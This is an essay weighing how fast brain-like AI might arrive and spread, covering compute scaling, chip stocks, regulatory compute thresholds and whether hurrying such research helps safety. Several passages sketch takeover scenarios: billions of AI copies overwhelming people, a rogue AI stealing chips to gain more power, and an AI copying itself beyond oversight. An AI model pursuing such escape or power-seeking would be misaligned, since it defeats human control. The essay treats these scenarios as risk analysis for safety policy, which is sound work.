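Greenblatt tests the comparison with AlphaZero using its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which also learned by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 2,400 to 4,000, or from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. By hour 40 it had used about 2.7 times as much compute as by hour 15.

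To generalise from this, he measures skill in standard deviations from the human median. A player two standard deviations above the median beats about 98 per cent of the others. The program gained about 1.9 standard deviations in those 25 hours, which would be more than four for every tenfold increase in compute. It didn't improve that fast throughout the human range, so he settles on an estimate of two to four.

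Greenblatt places a skilled human at 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman player at 7.5, which is 3 above the best human. The gap between the skilled human and the superhuman player is therefore 5.5 standard deviations. If each tenfold increase in compute adds r standard deviations, closing that gap takes 10^(5.5/r) times as much compute, which is about 24 times for r = 4 and 560 times for r = 2. Greenblatt gives a round range of 30 to 300 times.

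How long a 300-fold increase in training compute takes depends on how much the first human-level system needs. If Byrnes is right that 2 × 10²² FLOP will train one, 300 times as much is 6 × 10²⁴, less than a third of what GPT-4 took, and a small company could rent the chips. If the first version needs 10²⁷ FLOP, 300 times as much is far beyond any training run so far. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a 300-fold increase would take three and a half years and a 30-fold increase about two. The figures from Go therefore fit a sudden takeoff if brain-like AI takes little compute to train, and a gradual one if it takes a lot.

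Go may also be a poor guide to everything else. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra chips, usually adds about 1.2 standard deviations. He bases this partly on GPT-4, which did about one standard deviation better than its predecessor on human exams with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. At 1.2 per tenfold increase, just the last 3 standard deviations, from the best human to strongly superhuman, would take about 300 times as much. However, he gets 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase from the correlation between brain size and IQ. That might be more relevant to brain-like AI, though a weak correlation among people is limited evidence about machines with many times as many neurons.

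Greenblatt says he read the Go figures off a graph by eye. They also come from different points in a single training run, and separate runs, each designed for its own amount of compute, might produce different results. He thinks the gain might be closer to one standard deviation if the program couldn't search ahead while playing.

He also points out that computers took many years to get from weak to superhuman play in both chess and Go, partly by using human knowledge. Byrnes replies that the earlier Go programs correspond to language models, and that AlphaGo and its successors correspond to the new kind of AI that overtakes them. He calls the analogy imperfect, and Greenblatt uses it against him, arguing that if it holds, language models will do a large share of human work before brain-like AI beats the best humans, and that brain-like AI will need a year or two and vast computing resources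 to get there, rather than a small team with a few chips.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about the limits of computing, objects to using Go as an example. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that a very small network can predict everything that happens in Go, so most of a brain's capacity is no use for the game. AlphaZero won by using 5,000 specialised chips to play far more games than any person could in a lifetime. An AI can't get that much practice at running real companies, so if it has to learn from the real world, it may pass through the range of human ability much more slowly than AlphaZero did.

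### Ideas or chips

In his exchange with Greenblatt, Byrnes asked what the improvements in language-model algorithms actually were, and he later tried to answer the question himself in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). He describes two schools of thought. One holds that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other expects a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together make the algorithm many times more efficient. Byrnes belongs to the first school. If the second is right about brain-like AI, then brain-like AI will take off more slowly.

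Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of those years at small scale and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Byrnes attributes much of the difference to transformers' advantage over older networks, which grows with scale. A company that only bought more chips would therefore seem to have improved its algorithm. Excluding the transformer and a correction to how developers balance model size and data, he thinks the core learning algorithm has become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.

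This supports Byrnes only if the first brain-like AI is already fairly efficient. At 30 per cent a year, a 1,000-fold gap would take about 26 years to close. Byrnes expects a much smaller gap, since programmers might make a hasty first version run 20 times faster just by optimising it for their chips. He adds that brain-like AI wouldn't depend on ever better training data, and that researchers could test ideas quickly because each experiment would need so little computing power, though this last advantage depends on his low estimate of the compute required.

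Language models also improved in ways other than efficiency. Byrnes leaves out training by reward, and the long written reasoning it made possible, because they are hard to express as savings in compute. Developers took years to find and refine these methods, which greatly increased what language models could do. Byrnes doesn't consider the history of language models strong evidence for either school.

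### How much room is there at the top?

Cannell thinks machines have less room to improve on the brain than Byrnes does. He was responding to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that the brain uses around half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second on ten watts. A machine a million times more efficient would have only about one electronvolt for each operation, which he considers too little for ordinary circuits to compute reliably. Only exotic designs could get around this limit, and they would probably be much larger, slower or more prone to error.

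He makes a similar argument about software. Video game programmers learned within a few years to get nearly all the available performance out of each new machine, and no one, however clever, will ever run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600. Brains have been evolving for half a billion years, and distant species have evolved similar solutions. Researchers have since rediscovered those solutions as neural networks, so he thinks a vastly better design probably doesn't exist.

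Much of what Byrnes wants to add doesn't require a better design. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 100 million times the ten watts that Cannell attributes to the brain, so even a rather inefficient machine could have more neurons than a person or run in many copies. Cannell gives reason to doubt that a superintelligence would fit on a gaming chip, and he estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, well above Byrnes's guess. But he was arguing against a jump that takes hours or days, and he says much less against one that takes a year.

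Today's networks need far more data than a person, which also makes it hard to believe that they have already matched the brain's algorithm. Cannell counts every year without a sudden jump as evidence that none will come. This is a fair argument against people who expected a jump by now, but Byrnes expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until very late in its development, so years without a jump should change his mind very little.

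### Clumsy learners

People might get more warning if brain-like AI learned badly before it learned well. Work on continual learning gives some support to this hope, because in one experiment a model's ability to keep learning improved gradually as it was given more levels of memory. The experiment used HOPE, the Google design whose layers change at different speeds. Models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written texts. An ordinary model that relied on its current input forgot much of the first language when it learned the second. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, each extra level of memory helped, and with three levels HOPE did almost as well as if it had learned only one language.

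The researchers also put the new layers into Llama 3, an existing language model, much as Greenblatt predicts developers will do with brain-like algorithms. But the trials were small, and the largest model built entirely on the HOPE design had 1.3 billion parameters.

According to the essay, the next step could be large. If a method that works in small models also works in big ones, companies could add lasting learning to systems that already have more knowledge than any person.

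A clumsy learner might not alarm anyone, because most people would compare it with the best language models and conclude that it was a failure. Specialists would be better placed to see a reason for alarm, but their test results would soon be out of date because the AI would keep learning.

### Fewer chips, a smaller jump

Anyone who fears a sudden takeoff has a reason to want brain-like AI sooner, while there are fewer chips to run it on. This is probably the best argument for speeding up the research. The argument goes back to Shulman and Sandberg's conference paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) and Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

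Some AI researchers had predicted that cheap computers as powerful as the brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg notes that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, while machine intelligence had improved far less. The limit might be ideas, which don't come much faster when more people look for them. He doubts that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

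If the ideas come early, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If the ideas come late, computers will have improved by then, and the builders can immediately run many copies of the AI, run it faster or make it larger. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

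Sandberg therefore suggested that people who expect a late and sudden arrival should try to remove the software limits now or speed up whole brain emulation. He recognized that emulation research might reveal how thinking works and so lead to other kinds of AI first. He thought this would be a relatively good result, because the AI would arrive while hardware was still scarce. Bostrom later gave the same possibility as a reason for caution, and he also doubted that a slower takeoff would be desirable.

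Recent estimates show how scarce computing power still is. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. Sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace continued through 2026 and chips take three months to install, the equivalent of about 40 million H100s is running now. At the same rate, 400 million would be running in two and a half years.

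On Carlsmith's central figure, one H100 does about as much as one brain. The number of copies that the whole stock could run depends on what each copy needs:

| Chips needed for each copy | Copies on 40 million chips (now) | Copies on 400 million chips (mid-2029) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a very wasteful early version) | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 40 million | 400 million |
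| 1/50 (if the brain does only 2 × 10¹³ operations a second) | 2 billion | 20 billion |

These are upper limits, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts equivalent chips by their theoretical peak speed, memory might run out before computing speed does, and no AI would get every chip in the world. But the stock of chips in 2029 would run ten times as many copies as today's.

If each copy needs 1,000 chips, the difference matters. Forty thousand AIs are comparable to the staff of one large company, and people might be able to monitor them. If each copy needs a fiftieth of a chip, two billion AIs would be enough to overwhelm us, so having two billion instead of 20 billion hardly matters. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies by the time general AI arrives. Someone who believes that brain-like AI will run on a gaming chip therefore can't expect hurrying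 to help much, because the hardware overhang already exists. Companies created most of it by building data centres for language models.

The growth in the number of high-end chips has also weakened Cannell's case. He assumed there were fewer than a million. An AI that seized all of them would have needed almost twelve days to do 10²⁷ operations, ten times the top of his range for human-level training. With 40 million chips at full speed, it would take about seven hours.

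### A year for a year

Byrnes wants general AI to come later, other things being equal. He writes that safety researchers are making progress but are "nowhere near ready", and that they have to do this work well before the AI exists. A faster programme would give hardware less time to improve before general AI arrives, but it would take the same amount of time away from safety research.

Suppose people would lose control once 400 million copies of the AI were at work, and each copy needed one chip. If the AI arrived today, it would reach that number in mid-2029, when there would be enough chips. If it arrived in mid-2029, it would reach that number immediately. People would lose control on the same date in both cases, but by hurrying they would have the AI during the two and a half years they spent preparing.

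That might be a good trade. Researchers could test reward functions on a real system rather than argue about a hypothetical one, and governments would have something to react to. Suppose hurrying by T years gives people G extra years with an AI that is still limited, and a year of preparation at that stage is v times as useful as an earlier year. Hurrying then helps if v × G is greater than T. In the example, G and T are both 2.5, so hurrying helps if v is more than 1. Christiano, writing about language models, guessed that v was about 2.

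But running more copies of the AI might not require more chips. The copies could do research and find a version that needs a tenth as much computing power. If that took them six months, today's chips would run 400 million copies by the middle of 2027. People would then have given up two and a half years of preparation in exchange for half a year, which would count as only one year even if it were twice as useful.

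If Byrnes is right that a few person-years separate a relevant AI from a superintelligent one, G is close to zero and hurrying is almost all downside. He also doubts that v is high, because he thinks that by the time a brain-like AI is good enough to help with alignment, inventing a superintelligence will be much easier for it than making one safe.

Hurrying makes sense if each copy needs a great many chips and the algorithm is hard to improve after its first success. Otherwise the loss of preparation matters more. At one chip per copy, even 1 per cent of today's stock would run 400,000 AI researchers around the clock, which is probably enough to start improving the algorithm quickly. Preparation therefore matters more on the middle estimate of computing needs as well as on Byrnes's. Hurrying looks best if the first versions are as inefficient as Greenblatt expects, but he expects a fairly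 gradual arrival in that case, so hurrying would have less of a sudden jump to soften.

The size of the jump also depends on how fast companies build chips. If the stock stopped growing, an AI that arrived in 2029 would have no more hardware than one that arrived now. Slowing the growth of computing power would make the jump smaller without giving safety researchers less time. Sandberg considered deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long trend towards more powerful chips, but didn't expect anyone to want to.

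## Who could build it, and could it be governed?

Governments often use training compute to decide which AI developers to regulate. This works for language models because the most capable ones are trained in large data centres, which few companies can afford and which are hard to hide. Byrnes expects that researchers will train a brain-like AI on about ten chips. If he is right, a small group could build one without coming under these rules.

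### Where the thresholds are

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which special rules apply. President Biden introduced the first one in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024).

California's SB 53 took effect in 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reward training. Developers must publish a report before releasing such a model, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York uses the same two thresholds, which in practice cover a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for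 AI Regulation to Come*. The EU's threshold is lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The US Congress is considering stronger rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also used 10²⁶ operations (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Lori Trahan, one of its original co-sponsors, has since introduced a revised version, and other members of Congress have proposed two rival bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) consider SAFE the strongest, partly because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could go from seeming irrelevant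 to being superintelligent in less time.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The treaty would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site.

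| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Byrnes's guess (2 × 10²²) | One human lifetime (10²⁴) | Greenblatt's inefficient first version (10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| EU | 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²² and 10²⁴ | Monitored | On the edge of the ban | Banned |

The treaty would formally cover even Byrnes's training run, but inspectors might not find it. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in about two weeks at full speed, or five weeks at a more realistic 40 per cent. A group could therefore break the training limit while obeying the chip limit. The same 16 chips would need two to five years to do a human lifetime's worth of arithmetic, so the treaty would be a real obstacle if the central estimate is right. Scher and colleagues concede that AI not based on deep learning,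 the training of many-layered networks, would probably need far less computing power, and that their agreement "would not be robust" if such AI succeeded.

### Below the threshold

Suppose a twelve-person start-up trains a brain-like AI with 2 × 10²² FLOP, one 5,000th of the threshold in California's SB 53. The law wouldn't require the start-up to publish a safety plan or a report on the model, or to tell the state if the AI copied itself to an outside computer. Even above the threshold, the start-up would have to publish the model report only when it released the AI, and Byrnes doubts that anyone will release a brain-like AI before it is superintelligent.

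California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. Starting in January 2027, a state department will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

One solution is to regulate AI by what it can do. The European Commission can already classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if training it took little computing power. Capabilities are a more direct measure of risk than computing power, but officials first have to know that the model exists. A compute threshold has the advantage that developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before they start, whereas they may discover a dangerous ability only after training.

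Governments could also lower the threshold. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower its limit on computation as algorithms improve. To cover Byrnes's training run, the limit would have to be well below the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The agency would then have to monitor a great many harmless projects to find the dangerous one.

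### Tens of thousands of builders

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that once people know how to build the new kind of AI, those able to train a superintelligence from scratch "will probably number in the tens of thousands", spread around the world. He thinks it would help only marginally for governments to know where every giant data centre is and what code it runs.

His estimate depends less than it might seem on his low figure for computing power. At the 2025 rental price used earlier, a lifetime's arithmetic costs about $670,000, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. An inefficient version that needed 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $670 million, which would limit the field to rich companies and governments. If Greenblatt is right that the first version would be inefficient, the number of builders would start small and grow as researchers made it more efficient.

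If governments can't watch all the builders, they could try to stop the research that would make building possible. Byrnes thinks researchers will get to general AI by experimenting with small models and publishing papers and code online. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that discussing it is a waste of time. Governments keep nuclear designs secret, but he finds it hard to imagine them doing the same with papers about small models. When the United States restricted exports of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway, and the restrictions were unconstitutional.

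Scher and colleagues think governments will still have to restrict research, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview these people and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

That number resembles Byrnes's, but Scher and his co-authors count specialists who could make discoveries, while Byrnes counts everyone who could use a discovery once it is published. Governments might be able to watch ten thousand known specialists, but they couldn't make people forget a published algorithm, so restrictions on research would have to come before the discovery. The treaty's restrictions would start with machine learning and might extend to other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence.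 If brain-like AI looks unpromising until very late, as Byrnes expects, the restrictions might be extended too late to stop the decisive paper, which could come from a neuroscience laboratory that nobody was watching.

### The leaders' head start

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily give everyone a dangerous AI at the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better system. The largest investors therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and they have better systems by the time others match their earlier ones.

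If a leader trains with K times as much compute as a follower, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log K / log g years. This head start is about 6.3 years if K is 1,000 and g is 3. Pilz and colleagues call the time before a dangerous ability reaches malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". Companies could use it to find and fix software flaws before weaker AIs exploit them, and governments could tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

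Under Greenblatt's forecast, the critical period for brain-like AI would last more than a year, because the owners of large clusters would build it first. If Byrnes is right, followers would have enough chips to use the finished algorithm as soon as they learned how it worked, so having more chips would give the leaders no head start.

The first builder might not be a large company. Pilz and his co-authors assume that performance depends mainly on compute, so they expect large investors to lead. They allow for exceptions, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Brain-like AI could be another exception if the main thing missing is an idea, since a small laboratory might have it first.

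Large companies could still overtake the discoverer. If they had the same algorithm and 1,000 times as much compute, Greenblatt's usual figure of 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase would put their AI 3.6 standard deviations ahead. That lead would shrink if there were a limit to useful performance. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for instance, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them achieves little. Byrnes thinks AI could far exceed human ability. If he is right, tens of thousands of builders are less likely to all end up with equally powerful AIs.

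A better AI doesn't guarantee a good defence, though. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They also point out that an AI is hard to use for defence if its owners can't control it. If a company kept its brain-like AI switched off for this reason, it would only delay the danger, because others could eventually build the same thing. A head start therefore helps only if takeoff is slow enough to leave time for defences and the leaders can build them safely.

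### Many owners or a few

Cheap training also has an advantage. Scher and colleagues expect that on the present course, one to ten people would control superintelligence, with little public oversight. If an ordinary university could train a general AI, no company could charge whatever it liked for access or cut off its critics. Outsiders could check a developer's claims by repeating its training run. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups to explore a wider range of uses than companies do. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than an accident has good reason to want general AI to be cheap to train.

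But careless and hostile people could afford it too. Suppose 10,000 groups each build an AI, and the chances that they cause a catastrophe are independent. To keep the total risk below 10 per cent, each group's chance would have to be below about 1 in 95,000. Even if most groups were that careful, a few reckless ones would be enough to exceed the limit.

Cheap training might not spread power very far either. Even if tens of thousands of groups could build a superintelligence, one of them could still end up with all the power. The number of copies a group can run depends on how many chips it has. If each copy needs one H100, a start-up with ten can run ten copies, while the largest known data centre could run 1.5 million. Byrnes also thinks "power begets power" for these AIs, because the first one to steal some chips would be better able to steal more. He doesn't think a ban on closed-source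 AI would prevent this, since governments couldn't enforce it against small groups, and publishing the methods would make takeoff even faster.

Oversight of data centres could still be useful, even if it can't prevent training. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and shut down AIs that are doing harm. Better security would leave fewer chips for a rogue AI to take. These measures would help much more if an AI needed many copies to be dangerous than if a few were enough.

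### Keeping the method secret

A group that discovered how to build brain-like AI could keep the method secret and spend its lead on testing. Byrnes expects secrecy to gain months at best and doubts that anyone will try it. Rivals would need little further research and few chips to catch up. Even for language models, which need many chips, Scher and his co-authors estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

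Unpublished improvements also leak as employees move between companies, and other researchers find some of them independently. Thieves could take the method too, and the small group Byrnes has in mind might have weaker security than OpenAI or Anthropic, where Christiano reports recent intrusions.

Secrecy would also prevent most safety researchers from working on the AI and stop outsiders from judging how dangerous it was. The group would have to be competent and trustworthy, and its leaders would hold the concentrated power that cheap training was supposed to prevent. A few months could still be valuable if researchers had already worked out which tests to run and how to contain the AI during them.

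### Language models are getting cheaper too

The compute needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. At that rate of decline, developers could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP after about two years, 10²⁴ after a little over six and 2 × 10²² after about ten. It would take much longer at Byrnes's figure of 30 per cent a year, which covers only the core learning algorithm. Progress can also come in jumps. The invention of the transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

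The fixed thresholds are already becoming less useful. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, so California's rules for frontier models would not apply to them. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient training may make such definitions unsustainable. Some developers also publish a trained model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. People can then use the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't take it back.

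Language models could therefore also end up with thousands of builders, some of them careless or hostile. The main difference is that governments would have more time to prepare for language models. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a language model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, reproducing it with 10²⁴ FLOP would become possible about six years later at the present rate. If it first appeared in a brain-like AI trained with 2 × 10²² FLOP, small groups could reproduce it as soon as they learned the method.

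## Would a push replace language models or add to the danger?

Even if brain-like AI would be somewhat safer than language models, hurrying to build it could add to the danger. Companies would keep developing language models, so the extra money for brain-like AI might only make some kind of dangerous AI arrive sooner, or leave people to deal with two dangerous kinds, one after the other.

### From 10 per cent to 12

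An example with invented figures shows how small the benefit could be. Assume that the first kind of AI to become superintelligent settles what happens to humanity. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if that AI is a language model and 15 per cent if it is brain-like. If p is the chance that brain-like AI comes first, then

total risk = 0.15p + 0.20(1 − p)

A push raises p from 10 to 12 per cent and lowers the total risk from 19.5 to 19.4 per cent. But it also makes superintelligence arrive earlier, which leaves less time to prepare. If the earlier date adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, the total becomes 19.6 per cent, which is higher than without the push.

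The push would reduce the overall risk if it had a bigger effect on which kind came first. If it raised p to 16 per cent instead of 12, it would cut the risk by 0.3 points, more than the earlier date adds. At 14 per cent, the two effects would cancel out.

### Two transitions

The example assumes that the second kind of AI to arrive adds no risk, which might be true if the first superintelligence stopped anyone from building another. Otherwise people would have to survive both. With the same figures, the total risk is then 32 per cent whether language models come first (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15) or brain-like AI does (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20). Changing the order doesn't reduce the risk, and the push still loses time.

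The order matters if surviving one kind makes the other safer. Suppose whichever comes first halves the risk from the second. The total risk is then 26 per cent with language models first and 23.5 per cent with brain-like AI first, so raising p from 10 to 12 per cent lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points. One kind might also do more than the other to reduce the risk from what follows. If language models can help researchers make brain-like AI safe while they are still too weak to take over, brain-like AI should come second.

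A push does the most harm if nobody would otherwise have built brain-like AI, because it then creates the second danger and raises the total risk from 20 per cent to as much as 32 per cent.

### What the money could displace

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Some of that is for things other than language models, but spending on brain-like AI is tiny by comparison.

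One of the new laboratories is Flourish, a start-up that wants to build brain-inspired models using far less power than language models. It has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Another is at the Astera Institute. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb promises over $1 billion across ten years. George, who now leads Astera's AI research, once worked with Hawkins at Numenta. The two laboratories' combined funding is about 0.2 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend in one year. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes bets on other alternatives, such as AI that learns purely from reward, though these need not be brain-like.

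This money can add to spending on language models instead of replacing it. Alphabet, for example, makes the Gemini language models, and its investment arm put money into Flourish. McCaleb expects the dominant approach to keep producing remarkable results. He presents his own as a neglected alternative and doesn't predict that it will replace language models.

If Byrnes is right about computing needs, funding is a poor guide to who will succeed first. He estimates that training would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $13,000 at the 2025 rental price, and Flourish could pay for tens of thousands of such runs. In that case, the new laboratories lack the right idea rather than money, and it is hard to say how much another $100 million would improve their chances of finding it.

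Bostrom's point about the timing of emulation funding applies here too. If language models plateau, as Byrnes expects, brain-like AI will probably come first even without a push. If language models keep improving as they have in 2026, they may become superintelligent before a new laboratory produces significant results.

### What companies would do with a new design

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) for people who think general AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, meaning a new basic approach. He accepts for the sake of argument that it does need one and asks how long that would take. His method is Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which predicts that a situation that has lasted s years will last about s more. In one common form, the chance that it ends within t years is

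t / (s + t)

This equals 25 per cent when t is a third of s. Nine years have passed since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning. Alexander therefore gives a 25 per cent chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five. He thinks either could come sooner, because there are more researchers than ever and AIs will soon be helping them.

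Lindy's Law is a crude tool whose answer depends on which past discoveries count as paradigms, and it doesn't predict that the next paradigm will resemble a brain. Alexander's argument about how companies behave matters more for a push. He expects the leading companies to ignore new paradigms for as long as larger language models keep giving better results. If that stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying out proposals they already have, after which progress will continue from where language models left off. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, and they have now done that.

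If he is right, the companies that build language models now will end up with the new design. They would train it in the same data centres and under the same pressure to beat their rivals, so a safer design might not stay safe.

A push could do some good by changing which proposals are available. A company in a hurry might well use a tested reward function for kindness if one came with the design, but it probably wouldn't stop to invent one. This is a much stronger reason to work on the reward function than on the learning algorithm.

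### Will AI find the brain's methods anyway?

In 2025 Byrnes doubted that language models would discover the new paradigm, since he expected them to remain research aids like search engines. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he compared the missing insight to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers. The proof could still be simple, he argued, because many elegant ideas take a long time to discover.

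Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. AI has also become much better at AI research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for eight open-ended research problems and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem.

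It is now hard to compare such systems to a search engine. Still, a task of a few hours is much smaller than developing a theory of the cortex, and the Riemann hypothesis was at least precisely stated, whereas nobody has stated what the right theory of the cortex would look like. According to Byrnes, we could recognise a correct and complete theory because a programmer could turn it into a simulation that learns to see, talk and run a company. AI agents could therefore try thousands of candidate algorithms and keep those that learn best, and Byrnes estimates that each trial would need few chips.

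If AI agents are going to find the algorithm for brain-like AI within a few years, a human push to find it will make less difference to when it's found, whether earlier is better or worse. Even if people held back, language models would bring about a second transition.

AI might help less with the reward function than with the learning algorithm. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. AI agents do better when they can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that agents reduced ten measurable faults in small models, with methods that beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. An agent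 can test a learning algorithm by running it and measuring how much it learns, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a reward function will keep a superintelligence kind. So AI may speed up work on the learning algorithm, which is the dangerous half, more than work on the reward function, which is the protective half. Human effort is probably worth more on the reward function.

### The language of safety

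Byrnes warns that people who build new AI designs tend to describe them as safer. Campaigns to pause AI concentrate on language models, so a researcher who wants to replace language models with something more powerful can sincerely agree with the campaigners in disliking them. Byrnes imagines such a researcher concluding, "Clearly we are on the same team!" He says that almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous kind of research describes it as safer, using words such as "controllability", "robustness" and "adaptability". He expects these researchers to convince themselves, their colleagues and government regulators.

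Byrnes returned to the subject in a discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 online essay. He describes a researcher who left academic work on new AI designs for a training programme in AI safety, then went back to the same kind of work at a non-profit that presents itself as focused on safety. The researcher believes his work makes AI safer, but Byrnes thinks it only makes AI arrive sooner. Because the belief is sincere, Byrnes rejects the word "safetywashing", which suggests a company covering up what it wanted to do anyway. He compares such researchers to environmentalists who oppose nuclear power and so harm the environment they care about.

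Astera's announcement illustrates why the wording matters. McCaleb wants "safe, efficient and aligned AGI", and he suggests that systems built on the brain's principles could be more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive. But an AI could think and perceive as we do without caring about us. McCaleb's list of research problems includes how an agent works out which of its actions earned a rare reward, but not what the agent should be rewarded for. Byrnes has publicly urged George to solve the problem of what to reward before he works out how the cortex learns.

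Astera's *Neuro & AGI* warns of a real risk that AI "could destroy what humans care about", and AI safety is one of the programme's three parts. But Astera also plans to work in the open, because McCaleb thinks distributed research serves progress better than "locking insights away". If a brain-like AI needs only a few chips, tens of thousands of builders would learn how to make one from openly published research.

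### Mapping the drives

For safety research that might also help people build AI, Byrnes's rule is that researchers needn't hurry to publish a discovery necessary for making AI safe, as they often do, if it is also necessary for building general AI. Somebody will have to make that discovery before such AI exists. But an AI can become powerful without a reward function that produces kindness, so such a function may never exist unless someone deliberately looks for it.

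This explains why Byrnes wants people to leave the cortex alone but in 2023 supported connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect. He argued that a map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned and gives only indirect evidence of how it learned. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex so thoroughly that a complete map would add little. They know far less about the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the 2026 discussion, he estimates that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and says laboratories carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map wouldn't explain what any group does, but it would help researchers choose which to study first.

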